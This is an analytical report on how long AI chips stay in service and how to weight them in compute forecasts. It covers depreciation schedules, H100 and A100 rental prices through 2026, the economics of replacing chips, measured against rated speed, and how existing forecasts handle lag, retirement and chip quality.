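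The big cloud companies now depreciate their hardware over longer periods. Amazon went from three years to four in January 2020, and by 2023 or 2024 Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all reached six, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Among the smaller companies that rent out AI chips, CoreWeave uses six years, Lambda five and Nebius four. SiliconANGLE expects Amazon, Google and Microsoft to settle on five years, though it discloses that many of the companies it covers are sponsors.

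Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, thinks these lives are much too long. Ma (2025) reported in *What happens to old AI chips?* that Burry called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" and estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal thinks this misses the point, because old chips can still work even if the accounts are wrong or the investment earned too little.

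Conversely, Burry could be right about the accounts and the chips could still run for eight years, which matters more for a forecast. If a chip's earnings fall by 80 percent in three years, its owner has overstated its value but has no reason to unplug it as long as the remaining 20 percent covers the running costs.

The useful lives that companies declare in their accounts are poor evidence of when chips are retired, even apart from the incentive to stretch them. CoreWeave and Nebius both rent out Nvidia chips, but CoreWeave declares a life 50 percent longer, and it is hard to believe that its chips last that much longer. The six-year figure also covers ordinary servers, and the cloud companies adopted it before most of their spending on AI. A chip can also keep working after its book value reaches zero. Alpine Macro, a research firm quoted by Ma, says that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old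 TPUs at full utilisation.

Companies can also change a declared life suddenly. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* reported that in October 2026 Microsoft raised the declared life of its offices and data centres from 15 to 25 years. The change applies to the buildings, not the chips, but it means Microsoft expects its data centres to outlast four successive sets of six-year servers.

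Cottier and colleagues depreciate chips in a different way, because they want to know what a training run costs. In their method, a chip's value falls exponentially from its release, roughly as fast as newer chips improve in speed per dollar. The run is then charged with the value that its chips lose while it lasts:

> hardware cost of a run = value of the chips at the start − value at the end

If a chip loses about 30 percent of its value each year, a $30,000 chip is worth $21,000 a year after its release, and a 90-day run that starts then costs about $1,800 per chip before electricity and other equipment. Epoch AI uses the same rate in its older estimate of Nvidia's sales. The rate fits anecdotal evidence that A100s and H100s resold for about half their original price after two years. The method sets no retirement date, so a six-year-old chip still has 12 percent of its original value.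 It also assumes a steady decline, which the H100 did not follow in 2026.

### Rental prices to late 2026

Rental prices are better evidence than accounts, because someone is paying to use the chip. The longest series, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, covers one-year H100 contracts. The ranges cover the middle half of the market.

| Period | H100, dollars per hour, one-year contract |
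|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70 to 3.40 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20 to 2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90 to 2.10 |
| October 2025 | 1.45 to 1.95 |
| January 2026 | 1.50 to 2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.00 to 2.70 |
| April 2026 | 2.10 to 2.70 |

The middle of the range of Hopper rents rose by almost 40 percent in five months, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwells arrived. But demand for AI coding tools and image generation jumped. Memory prices also rose sharply, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, so some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. By March 2026, it was nearly impossible to find an H100 for rent on any terms.

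Prices for the rest of 2026 come from other measures, which don't agree well. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the trading platform Ornn put the H100 at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The marketplace Akash Network gave its own average as $2.73 on 3 November. An H100 therefore rented for around $3 an hour in autumn 2026, about the same hourly rate as a one-year contract in early 2023.

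A100 rents also held up. An A100 rented for $1.35 an hour in December 2025 by one index and for $1.49 on Akash Network in November 2026. Those figures aren't strictly comparable, but the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using Ornn's data, also found that A100 rents had risen since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that all the models the firm tracked rented for 9 to 143 percent more than they would have if their rents had fallen in a straight line over six years. In eastern China, A100s rented for an average of 6.77 yuan (roughly a dollar) an hour in October, and Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* reports that the cheapest offers went first.

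Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds that the median posted price of chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The listings behind these medians change from month to month, but they suggest that the shortage did not keep the price of every old chip from falling.

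Many of these figures come from companies with an interest in the market. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals, Ornn and Akash Network run trading platforms, and Andreessen Horowitz is an investor. But the same indices also recorded falling prices in 2024 and 2025, so the rise is probably real.

### The argument about the resale market

When asked how long its chips last, Nvidia points to a second-hand market in which chips move on from training to inference and then to general scientific computing. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, from the university's centre for technology policy, argues that this market can't support lives of five or six years. The argument has three parts:

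- **Too few buyers.** Nvidia's data-centre revenue exceeded $115 billion a year, and the buyers of older chips are a market a fraction of that size. A buyer also needs power, cooling and expertise, so the potential buyers are largely the same companies as the potential sellers.
- **Too much new supply.** Each new generation lowers what anyone will pay for the previous one. When Tesla cut the prices of its new cars, used ones lost 25 to 30 percent of their value in a year. Old chips face similar pressure every 12 to 18 months.
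- **Low rents.** H100 rents had fallen from over $8 an hour to $2.10 by 17 December 2025, and A100 rents to $1.35. Princeton CITP concludes that rents had collapsed to operating expenses plus a small margin.

The claim about rents is wrong by a wide margin. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), estimates that a rack of 72 GB200s costs about $0.2 million a year to run, including electricity, maintenance and networking, or 32 cents per chip-hour. The table scales this figure down using Epoch AI's estimates of the chips' power use.

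| Chip | Power, including network | Running cost per hour | Rent, December 2025 | Rent, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 watts | about $0.22 | $2.10 | $2.73 |
| A100 | 926 watts | about $0.14 | $1.35 | $1.49 |

Even near the bottom of the market, both chips rented for more than nine times their estimated running cost. An owner who leases space for the chips pays more than this estimate, but even triple the running cost would leave most of the rent. Electricity alone would use up $2.10 an hour only if it cost $1.45 per kilowatt-hour, more than ten times a typical industrial price. Hardly any A100s or H100s should therefore have left service for failing to cover their running costs.

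The low A100 rent can also be read as a sign that renters still wanted old chips. An A100 has about a third of an H100's rated speed but rented for 64 percent as much. If renters had stopped wanting old chips, that percentage should have been lower.

Princeton CITP also predicted that once Blackwell became common, running H100s in data centres short of power would be "untenable at any rental price". Blackwell already supplied over half of Nvidia's H100e when the prediction appeared, and H100 rents then rose. The prediction may have been wrong partly because CITP put Blackwell's efficiency at 25 times the H100's. Epoch AI's numbers put it at less than twice the H100's, based on rated speed.

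The rest of the argument may still hold. Rental prices rose in 2026 because chips were scarce, and if supply catches up, they could start falling again as they did in 2024 and 2025. An A100's rent would then have to drop by about nine tenths before its owner had a reason to switch it off, unless the owner could replace it with a better chip.

### Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1

In the biggest known transaction in older chips, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Hoppers make up 87 percent of the chips at Colossus 1 and supply 72 percent of its computing capacity, which totals 276,000 H100 equivalents. Most had been running for 15 to 20 months.

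The lease doesn't establish an exact rental price for a Hopper, because the amount of Colossus 2 capacity it includes is unknown. If the payment had covered Colossus 1 alone, it would have come to more than $6 per H100e-hour, over twice the market rate. As a rough comparison, under a second SpaceX contract, Google was to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI presumes to be Blackwells, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that rate, Anthropic's payment would cover Colossus 1 and about 100,000 H100e at Colossus 2.

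The deal shows that a leading developer was willing to pay for 200,000 Hoppers more than a year after Blackwell went on sale. SpaceX was filling Colossus 2 with Blackwells and handed the older site to another company. As far as anyone has reported, it scrapped no chips, so the deal did not shrink the world's fleet.

### When a newer chip is worth more in the same space

Scrapping a profitable chip makes sense only if something better could use its power. Suppose an owner has one megawatt for computing equipment and can't get more. The first four rows below use Epoch AI's figures for power and for three-year rents in August 2025. The last two use Ornn's prices for September 2026 and assume a GB200 rents for the same price as a standalone B200.

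| One megawatt | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 688 | 478 |
| H100e | 688 | 1,210 |
| Rent per chip-hour, August 2025 | $1.30 | $3.30 |
| Income per year | $7.8 million | $13.8 million |
| Rent per chip-hour, September 2026 | $3.28 | $6.75 |
| Income per year | $19.8 million | $28.3 million |

Running costs are about the same on both sides, because the power is the same. Replacing the H100s therefore pays if

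> extra income per year × years of use > price of the new chips − resale value of the old ones + rent lost during the swap

Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of a GB200 rack at about $3 million without the building, or $20 million for the whole megawatt. At the rents of August 2025, the replacement would bring in an extra $6.0 million a year. If the old chips were worthless, it would pay for itself in 3.3 years at those rents and in 2.3 years at the rents of September 2026. If the owner could sell each H100 for $14,000, about half its original price, those times would fall to 1.7 and 1.2 years.

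Higher rents for old chips therefore don't reliably show that the chips will stay in place. Between January and October 2026, H100 rents rose by 35 percent and B200 rents by 120 percent, so the gain from replacing an H100 grew even as the H100 became more valuable. Rising server prices made replacement less attractive. If the new chips cost a third more, the payback time without resale would go from 2.3 years back to about three.

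An owner with a megawatt of unused capacity would get a much better return on the same GB200s. At August 2025 rents, they would earn about $12.5 million a year after running costs and recover their purchase price in 1.6 years. New chips should therefore go into unused capacity first, and replacement should become common only when new chips are easier to get than power. That condition did not hold in early 2026, when SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the new capacity due to come online until August or September.

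These payback times are longer than the one year that Carpinelli and colleagues calculate for a new data centre. They use quoted cloud prices of $6.6 to $10.1 million a year per rack, or $10 to $16 per chip-hour. At the three-year contract price of $3.30 per chip-hour, their rack and its share of the building would take 2.4 years to pay back. The lower price is the better guide because long contracts account for most rentals by value.

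How much compute new chips add depends heavily on where they go. A megawatt of GB200s adds 1,210 H100e in a new building, but only 522 if it replaces Hoppers that nobody else can house, because the 688 H100e removed offset 57 percent of the gain. A forecaster who expects power to limit the industry should subtract the displaced chips from chip sales.

### Retirements and second lives

Evidence of chip retirements is scarce. Epoch AI's records of AI clusters include sites that have closed or changed their chips, but Epoch acknowledges that a cluster going offline is harder to notice than a new one starting up. Neither Princeton CITP nor SiliconANGLE names an owner that has switched off working Hoppers to make room for Blackwells. Such replacements therefore probably weren't common by late 2025, though owners have little reason to announce them.

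Chips that change owners can be counted twice if the records list them under both the old and the new owner. Epoch AI expects the error to be small. If chips stay with their first owner for three years and total computing power grows 2.3-fold a year, second-hand chips can make up at most a twelfth of the total.

Contract renewals are better evidence that old chips keep working. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years before. It describes some renewals as lasting four years "though 2028", but a four-year contract renewed in 2026 would end in 2030. The chips will have been in service for four or five years if these contracts end in 2028, or six or seven if they end in 2030.

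It is less clear whether chips move from training to inference as they age. SiliconANGLE describes a "value cascade" in which a chip trains leading models for two years, answers users' requests for two more and spends its last two on work that can wait. This is plausible, but it is a framework rather than a measurement. Google's old TPUs fit the pattern if they are running finished models, as Alpine Macro's argument implies. The Colossus 1 lease may also fit, depending on what Anthropic does with the chips.

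SemiAnalysis reports nearly the reverse. Large models that activate only part of their network for each word run best on the newest racks, which link many chips closely together, while H100s can still offer the best value for training. 정 lists both real-time inference and the training of small and medium-sized models as uses for the H100. A forecaster therefore can't assume that older chips only do inference and leave the new ones free for training. Some of the newest chips will probably serve users while Hoppers train models, at least until 2028 if the renewed contracts run to term.

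## Rated speed and measured speed: evidence on chip quality

Hoppers can be good value for training while the newest racks are better for serving users, so no single number, including H100e, fully describes how useful a chip is. The size of the error from using H100e in a forecast depends mostly on what the chip is used for.

### From rated speed to H100e

Epoch AI expresses a chip in H100e by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. For example, Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak of 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 H100e.

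| Chip | Rated 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | about 5,000 | 2.53 |
| GB300 | about 5,000 | 2.53 |
| TPU v7 | about 4,600 | 2.3 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 1 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,500 to 1,600 (disputed) | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| Trainium2 | 1,299 | 0.66 |
| A100 | 624 (whole numbers only) | 0.32 |
| Ascend 910B | 560 to 800 (disputed) | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Siyuan 590 | 512 (disputed) | 0.26 |
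| H20 | 296 | 0.15 |

The H20's speed is calculated from its total processing performance, a measure in American export rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H20 scores 2,368, and dividing by eight bits gives a speed of 296.

The Chinese ratings are the least certain. Published figures for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and Epoch AI uses 8-bit figures twice as high. It found no published 8-bit figure for the 910C, so it assumes roughly double the 16-bit speed. For Cambricon's Siyuan 590, it uses 512 trillion, from a press article. The research firm Bernstein gives a total processing performance that implies 562 trillion. A slide reportedly from a talk by Cambricon's co-founder implies 690 trillion, if the chip is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The Siyuan 590 could be worth 0.26 to 0.35 H100e,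 depending on the source.

### The same chip in different number formats

Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* explains that formats with fewer bits per number are less precise but need less storage and computation. Halving the bits usually doubles a chip's rated speed. It does so for both the A100 and the H100, so an A100 is rated at 0.32 times the speed of an H100 whether both use 16 bits or both use 8.

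The ratio changes when only one of the chips supports a format. The A100's 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers, but developers normally train with floating-point numbers, which cover a much wider range. The H100 has an 8-bit floating-point format, FP8, and Blackwell adds 4-bit formats. According to *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025), Blackwell's core arithmetic runs twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in the 16-bit format BF16, and four times as fast in 4-bit formats. Its 6-bit formats are no faster than its 8-bit ones.

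| Formats used in the training run | A100 | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on every chip | 0.32 | 1 | 2.5 |
| FP8 where the chip has it | 0.16 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4-bit where the chip has it, otherwise FP8 | 0.16 | 1 | 5.1 |

Each row compares a chip's rated speed with that of an H100 in the same run. An A100's rated speed relative to an H100 halves once the H100s switch to FP8, because the A100 has to stay at 16 bits. A run that uses 16-bit numbers throughout gains nothing from a chip's support for FP8 or 4-bit arithmetic.

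New number formats take years to spread. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 each gained early users within two years, reached half of training runs by about the third year and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it could be standard by around 2028, more than five years after the first H100s shipped. A forecaster therefore shouldn't credit a chip with a new format's full speed from its first day on sale.

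Leading developers may switch earlier. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in BF16, but its Llama 4 and Cohere's Command A reportedly used FP8, according to the Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*. Switching takes work because engineers have to find the parts of the network that tolerate low precision, keep the rest at 16 bits and watch the run for signs of damage, as Lockwood describes in *Low precision training*. Epoch AI expects that 4-bit training may follow, but says that keeping it stable is still difficult.

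### What the rating leaves out

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them, and the H20 shows how much this can matter. To meet American export thresholds, Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed but not its memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads 4 trillion bytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 trillion for the H100. According to IFP, a think tank, the H100 exceeds the export threshold for total processing performance almost tenfold.

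A simple model of a chip's speed on a task is

> speed = the smaller of (rated speed) and (bytes read per second × operations per byte)

| Operations per byte | H100, trillion per second | H20, trillion per second | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 168 | 200 | 1.19 |
| 200 | 670 | 296 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 1,979 | 296 | 0.15 |

When a model writes an answer for one user, the chip performs about two operations for each 8-bit number it reads. Serving 25 users together raises that to 50, and at that level an H20 is slightly better than an H100 for inference. In training, the chip processes thousands of words or more each time it reads the model, so it performs many more operations per byte, and the H20's value falls to 0.15 of an H100, the ratio of their rated speeds.

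The amount of memory matters as well as its speed. An H200 counts as exactly one H100e even though it has more memory, at 141 gigabytes. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) compared the B200 with the B300, which has 50 percent more memory, by replaying recorded sessions of AI coding agents. Eight B300s could keep about 43 million tokens (words or parts of words) of earlier context in fast memory, while eight B200s could keep only about 22 million. The gap is larger than 50 percent because the model takes up the same amount of memory on both.

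The same tests show that software updates can quickly change how chips compare. On one model, AMD's MI355X matched the B200 in performance per dollar until 21 August 2026, when improvements to a widely used program put the B200 ahead. Older chips can also lose support, as Quilici and colleagues found when Hoppers ran the very large model Kimi K3 poorly, partly because the software's maintainers hadn't focused on tuning it for those chips.

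Patel and Nishball's August 2025 benchmarks show that better software raised 16-bit utilisation from 34 to 54 percent during 2024 for a model of GPT-3's size trained on 128 H100s. The H100 had already been on sale for more than a year by then. A forecaster who relies on a new chip's utilisation in its first few months will probably underestimate utilisation in the years when most of those chips are in use.

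Reliability affects large runs most. Meta's 16,384 H100s had one failure every five hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every 48 minutes. If each failure stopped training for ten minutes, the smaller cluster would lose 3 percent of its time and the larger one 21 percent. Developers of the largest runs therefore need more reliable chips or faster recovery to match the utilisation of smaller runs.

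### Measured speed in training

Published utilisation figures often aren't comparable. *MFU BF16 FP8 Complete Guide* (manishklach) points out that a reported 50 percent can mean very different things depending on whether a team divides by the FP8 peak or the BF16 peak.

The table puts several results on both bases. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives the speed while the run was going. The two whole-run figures are the total arithmetic, at six operations per active parameter per token, divided by the chip-hours that Meta and DeepSeek published. The GB200 results come from Nvidia's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* and are for a small model, Llama 3 8B, on one of the 72-chip racks.

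| Run | Chip and format | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of the rating for that format | Share of the 8-bit rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, while running | H100, 16-bit | 380 to 430 | 38 to 43% | 19 to 22% |
| Llama 3 405B, whole run | H100, 16-bit | 342 | 35% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3, whole run | H800, mostly 8-bit | 343 | 17% | 17% |
| Nvidia's test | GB200, 16-bit | 1,165 | 47% | 23% |
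| Nvidia's test | GB200, 8-bit | 1,547 | 31% | 31% |
| Nvidia's test | GB200, 4-bit | 1,850 | 18% | 37% |

The usual assumption of 40 percent utilisation, which Dean also makes, fits 16-bit ratings, but H100e totals use 8-bit ratings. A forecaster who counts each H100e at its 8-bit rating of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s and assumes 40 percent utilisation gets 792 trillion FLOP/s per H100, about twice what Meta achieved. This error is larger than most of the real differences between chips. A consistent estimate uses either 40 percent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100e or closer to 20 percent of the 8-bit rating.

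The gap between the first two rows probably comes mostly from interruptions and restarts. Developers usually report the speed while a run is working normally, so their figures are somewhat too high for a calculation based on calendar time.

Lower precision helped much less than the ratings suggest. In Nvidia's test, going from 16 to 8 bits doubled the rated speed but made training only 1.33 times as fast. Going to 4 bits quadrupled the rating and gave a factor of 1.59. Both results fit the same explanation, in which about half the time in the 16-bit run went on arithmetic that speeds up with lower precision and the other half on everything else:

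> speed-up at 8 bits = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/2) = 1.33
>
> speed-up at 4 bits = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6

If that is right, even infinitely fast arithmetic would only have doubled the speed of this run. The fit is rough because Nvidia kept a few layers at 16 bits. A larger model might also spend a larger share of its time on arithmetic.

DeepSeek's H800 chips were no faster than Meta's, even though they worked mostly in 8 bits and Meta's worked in 16. However, DeepSeek-V3 uses only part of its network for each token, which means more traffic between chips, and Nvidia had slowed the H800's links to comply with export rules. The comparison is therefore better evidence that slow links reduce training speed than that FP8 does little to increase it.

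### MLPerf and the gain from Hopper to Blackwell

MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark in which companies time their systems training a fixed model to a fixed quality. It measures finished work, so there is no need to choose a peak speed. Nvidia's own summaries of three rounds compare Blackwell with Hopper using equal numbers of chips.

| Round | Model | Blackwell chip | Measured gain | Rated gain, 8-bit |
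|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | GPT-3 175B | B200 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| June 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B | GB200 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| November 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B | GB300 | over 4 | 2.5 |

In the first two rounds, Blackwell delivered about 87 percent of its rated gain. A forecaster could correct for this by counting a GB200 as 2.2 H100s instead of 2.53. Blackwells made up 56 percent of the H100e in Nvidia's installed base in October 2025, so the correction would lower the H100e total by only about 7 percent.

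The third result goes in the opposite direction. Nvidia used 4-bit arithmetic for much of the work in that round, and the GB300 is faster than the GB200 at 4 bits, which an 8-bit rating doesn't reflect. The format probably doesn't explain the whole jump, because 4-bit training was only 1.2 times as fast as 8-bit in Nvidia's test on the smaller model, whereas the benchmark result nearly doubled between June and November. Better software must account for part of the rest.

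MLPerf runs last minutes or hours, and the vendor's engineers tune them. The runs don't include the failures and delays of a months-long run, which were serious for the GB200 in its first year. So 2.2 is a reasonable value for a GB200 in a mature 8-bit run, but it's probably too high for the first large runs on the chip. Values above 4 apply only to developers who can train in 4 bits without harming the model, and few have said they do this.

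### Training on Chinese chips

Whether developers can train on the Ascend 910C at all matters more than the uncertainty about its rating. If Epoch AI's assumption holds, the 910C is worth about 0.8 H100e at both 8 and 16 bits. But Ríos and colleagues found only one notable AI company, Zhipu AI, that documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips. They add that DeepSeek and others have reportedly trained on them without saying so in their technical reports, and that some announcements exist only in Chinese.

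Public results are mixed. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascends at 30 percent utilisation. That is not far below Meta's figures, but Huawei designed the chips and its engineers know them best. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascends, failed to complete the run and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. The newspaper attributed the problems to unstable hardware, slow links and immature software, none of which affects a chip's rated speed.

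Forecasters estimating China's training compute should therefore treat Huawei's H100e as an upper limit and the H20 as weak for training but useful for inference.

### One run on several generations

In the usual method of training, many copies of a model each process a different batch of data and then average their gradients. No copy can start the next step until the slowest has finished. If a run mixes GB200s and H100s and gives every chip the same amount of work, a GB200 is no more useful than an H100.

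Suppose a developer has 20,000 H100s and 10,000 GB200s, or 45,300 H100e in total. If every chip is given the same amount of work, the run proceeds as if it had 30,000 H100s, or 66 percent of the total. The GB200s alone would supply 25,300 H100e, so adding the 20,000 H100s raises the speed by less than a fifth. With equal work per chip, adding H100s helps only if there are more than 1.53 per GB200. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.48 Hoppers per Blackwell at the end of 2025. A single run that split work equally across all of them would have been slightly slower than one that used only the Blackwells.

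Engineers can avoid most of this loss by running each copy of the model on chips of one generation and sending more data to the faster copies. They then have to keep each copy's share of the data balanced as the software changes. If every copy must use the same number format, the older Hopper chips also rule out 4-bit training. In Nvidia's test, a GB200 ran 16 percent slower at 8 bits than at 4 bits.

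Splitting training between distant sites can slow it further. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the corrections take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and sending them between two sites takes 6.5 seconds over a connection of one terabit per second. Meta's 16,384 H100s took about six seconds for a step on 16 million tokens, so two such sites would take about as long to exchange corrections as to calculate them, unless they could do both at once. Faster connections and less frequent exchanges help.

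Developers have done some of this in practice:

- Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several data centres, keeping all the chips synchronised. The chips were all TPU v4s, and Google owns the network between its sites.
- The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on three continents in 2024 by exchanging corrections only once every hundred steps. It reported that the chips were busy 83 percent of the time. The run used about 600 times less compute than Llama 3 405B.
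- OpenAI's mix of Hopper and GB200 systems for GPT-5.2 may be another case, but neither OpenAI nor Nvidia has said whether the two generations worked together in one stage or separately in different ones.

Only four leading models in Epoch AI's frontier-lifespan data used more than one chip design. They show that mixed runs are possible, but developers seem to avoid them when they can. To estimate the size of the largest training run, a forecaster should start with the biggest group of similar chips that have fast connections and add other chips only at a substantial discount. The total in H100-equivalents (H100e) is a much better guide to the compute available for experiments and inference, which rarely need the whole fleet to run in sync.

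### Why inference capacity grew faster

In November 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its rated 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Agentic inference means running models on long tasks with many steps. The estimate, described in the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), compares all chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all chips sold by the second quarter of 2026. The 90 percent interval for the 4.6-fold figure is 4.2 to 5.1, but it reflects only uncertainty about how many chips of each type vendors had sold.

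Epoch AI's index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Memory, links and low-precision arithmetic therefore count for much more in this index than in H100e. One GB300 equals eight H200s on the index, although its rated 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times that of one H200. Blackwells made up about half of the world's rated compute in mid-2026 but 73 percent of its agentic capacity, so an H100e of Blackwell supplied 2.7 times as much agentic capacity as an H100e of other chips.

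Other evidence supports the direction of this result but not its size. Nvidia claims that GB300 racks can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s, on one model and at one target speed, although their rated speed per watt is only about 1.7 times as high. Epoch AI's check of its index against Kimi K3 points the other way. The GB300 achieved only about half the modelled throughput, though the index doesn't account for immature software.

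The 4.6-fold growth doesn't apply to training, because training has no stored context to reread. The model processes every token afresh in large batches, so arithmetic limits its speed far more than in inference. Most training also can't yet use the 4-bit formats that help Blackwell with inference. In 8-bit training, a GB200 measured 2.2 times as fast as an H100, slightly below the rated gain, so training capacity probably grew by a little less than 2.6-fold.

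Reinforcement learning is a partial exception. In this later stage of training, the model writes many answers, which is inference, and learns from the ones that score well. A developer that spends much of its training budget this way would get some of the extra growth. Better inference chips could also free other chips for training, but only if users' demand grew more slowly than the capacity to serve them.

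The gap between the two growth rates should also narrow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the total grew 4.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Rubin scores only 2.2 times as high as the GB300 on Epoch AI's index, although its 8-bit rating is 3.5 times as high. For this kind of inference, counting chips in H100e understated the gain from moving to Blackwell and will overstate the gain from moving to Rubin.

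## How existing forecasts treat lag, retirement and quality

Forecasts of AI compute have different starting points. Dean starts from chip factories. *GATE*, a model of the whole economy, starts from investment. An Epoch AI essay on lead times starts from how long it takes to build data centres and chip factories. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest training run from its cost, without estimating the stock of chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI added a short outlook for the leading developers. None of the five accounts for all three of lag, retirement and differences between chip generations.

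| Forecast | Delay before chips count | Retirement | Weighting of generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | None | Chips usable for about four years | Rated speed relative to an H100, with a minimum |
| *GATE* | None, but fast growth costs more | About 30 percent a year | Speed per dollar when bought |
| Epoch AI, lead times | About a year more for each tenfold increase in scale | None | None, because it counts dollars |
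| Epoch AI, compute thresholds | Only through the chips that past runs used | None | Speed per dollar of the chips in the largest run |
| Epoch AI, 2026 outlook | One or two quarters | None | 8-bit rated speed |

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean projected that the world would have 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, up from 10 million in March 2025. He expected chip efficiency, meaning speed per unit of chip area, to grow 1.35-fold a year, in line with its past trend, and the total area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65-fold a year. He multiplied these rates to get overall growth of about 2.25-fold a year.

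The production rate depends on two bottlenecks, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. Dean expected the capacity for each to double every year, then divided that growth rate by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. He did not expect a shortage of silicon wafers before 2028. AI chips used at most 3 percent of the relevant production lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2023, and he expected them to need no more than about 40 percent by 2027. After that, he expected limited wafer supply to slow production growth to around 1.25-fold a year.

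| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chip efficiency (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area produced, in millions of H100-sized chips | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| H100e produced, millions | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| H100e available at year end, millions | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

The last row is close to a running total. Dean assumed that 2 million H100e existed before 2023. Adding each year's production to that gives 20 million for the end of 2025 and 105 million for the end of 2027, so he must have removed some chips. According to a footnote, chips are usable for roughly four years, and a strict four-year life would leave 101 million at the end of 2027. Retirement makes a difference of only about 5 percent here, and its effect is usually small in a boom.

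Dean counts chips as available in the year they are produced, with no allowance for deployment lag. His projected chip stock grows 2.5-fold during 2027, so a one-quarter lag would leave about 80 million H100e running at the end of that year, and a two-quarter lag would leave about 63 million.

He also counted only chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,000, about a quarter of the H100's, and at least 4 per square millimetre. He set the performance threshold just below the A100's 4,992, so Nvidia's older V100 and its H20 don't count. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 clears that threshold by 2 percent if its lowest published rating is right. The cutoff hardly affects the world total, because all the H20s that Nvidia sold supply only about 0.2 million H100e, but it would make an estimate of China's inference capacity too low.

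The number format matters far more. Dean expected Rubin to be six times as fast as an H100 with 2.4 times the chip area, which makes it 2.5 times as fast per unit of area. Nvidia rates it at four H100s in the 16-bit format he used, or almost nine at 8 bits. In the extreme case where all of 2027's production is Rubin, with the chip area Dean assumed, his 25 million units of area would supply 42 million H100e on the 16-bit rating or 92 million on the 8-bit one. The stock at the end of the year would then be 82 or 132 million. The real mix will include Blackwells and other chips, which narrows the gap, but anyone checking the 100 million figure in 2027 will still have to choose a format first.

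### GATE: a price instead of a delay

*GATE* follows the world's stock of compute with one equation:

> yearly change in the stock = (I × H) − (δ × Q)

Q is the stock, in FLOP per year. I is spending on new chips at their normal price, H is the FLOP per year that a dollar buys, and δ is the depreciation rate, about 0.3. Improvements in H apply only to new purchases, while software efficiency multiplies the whole stock.

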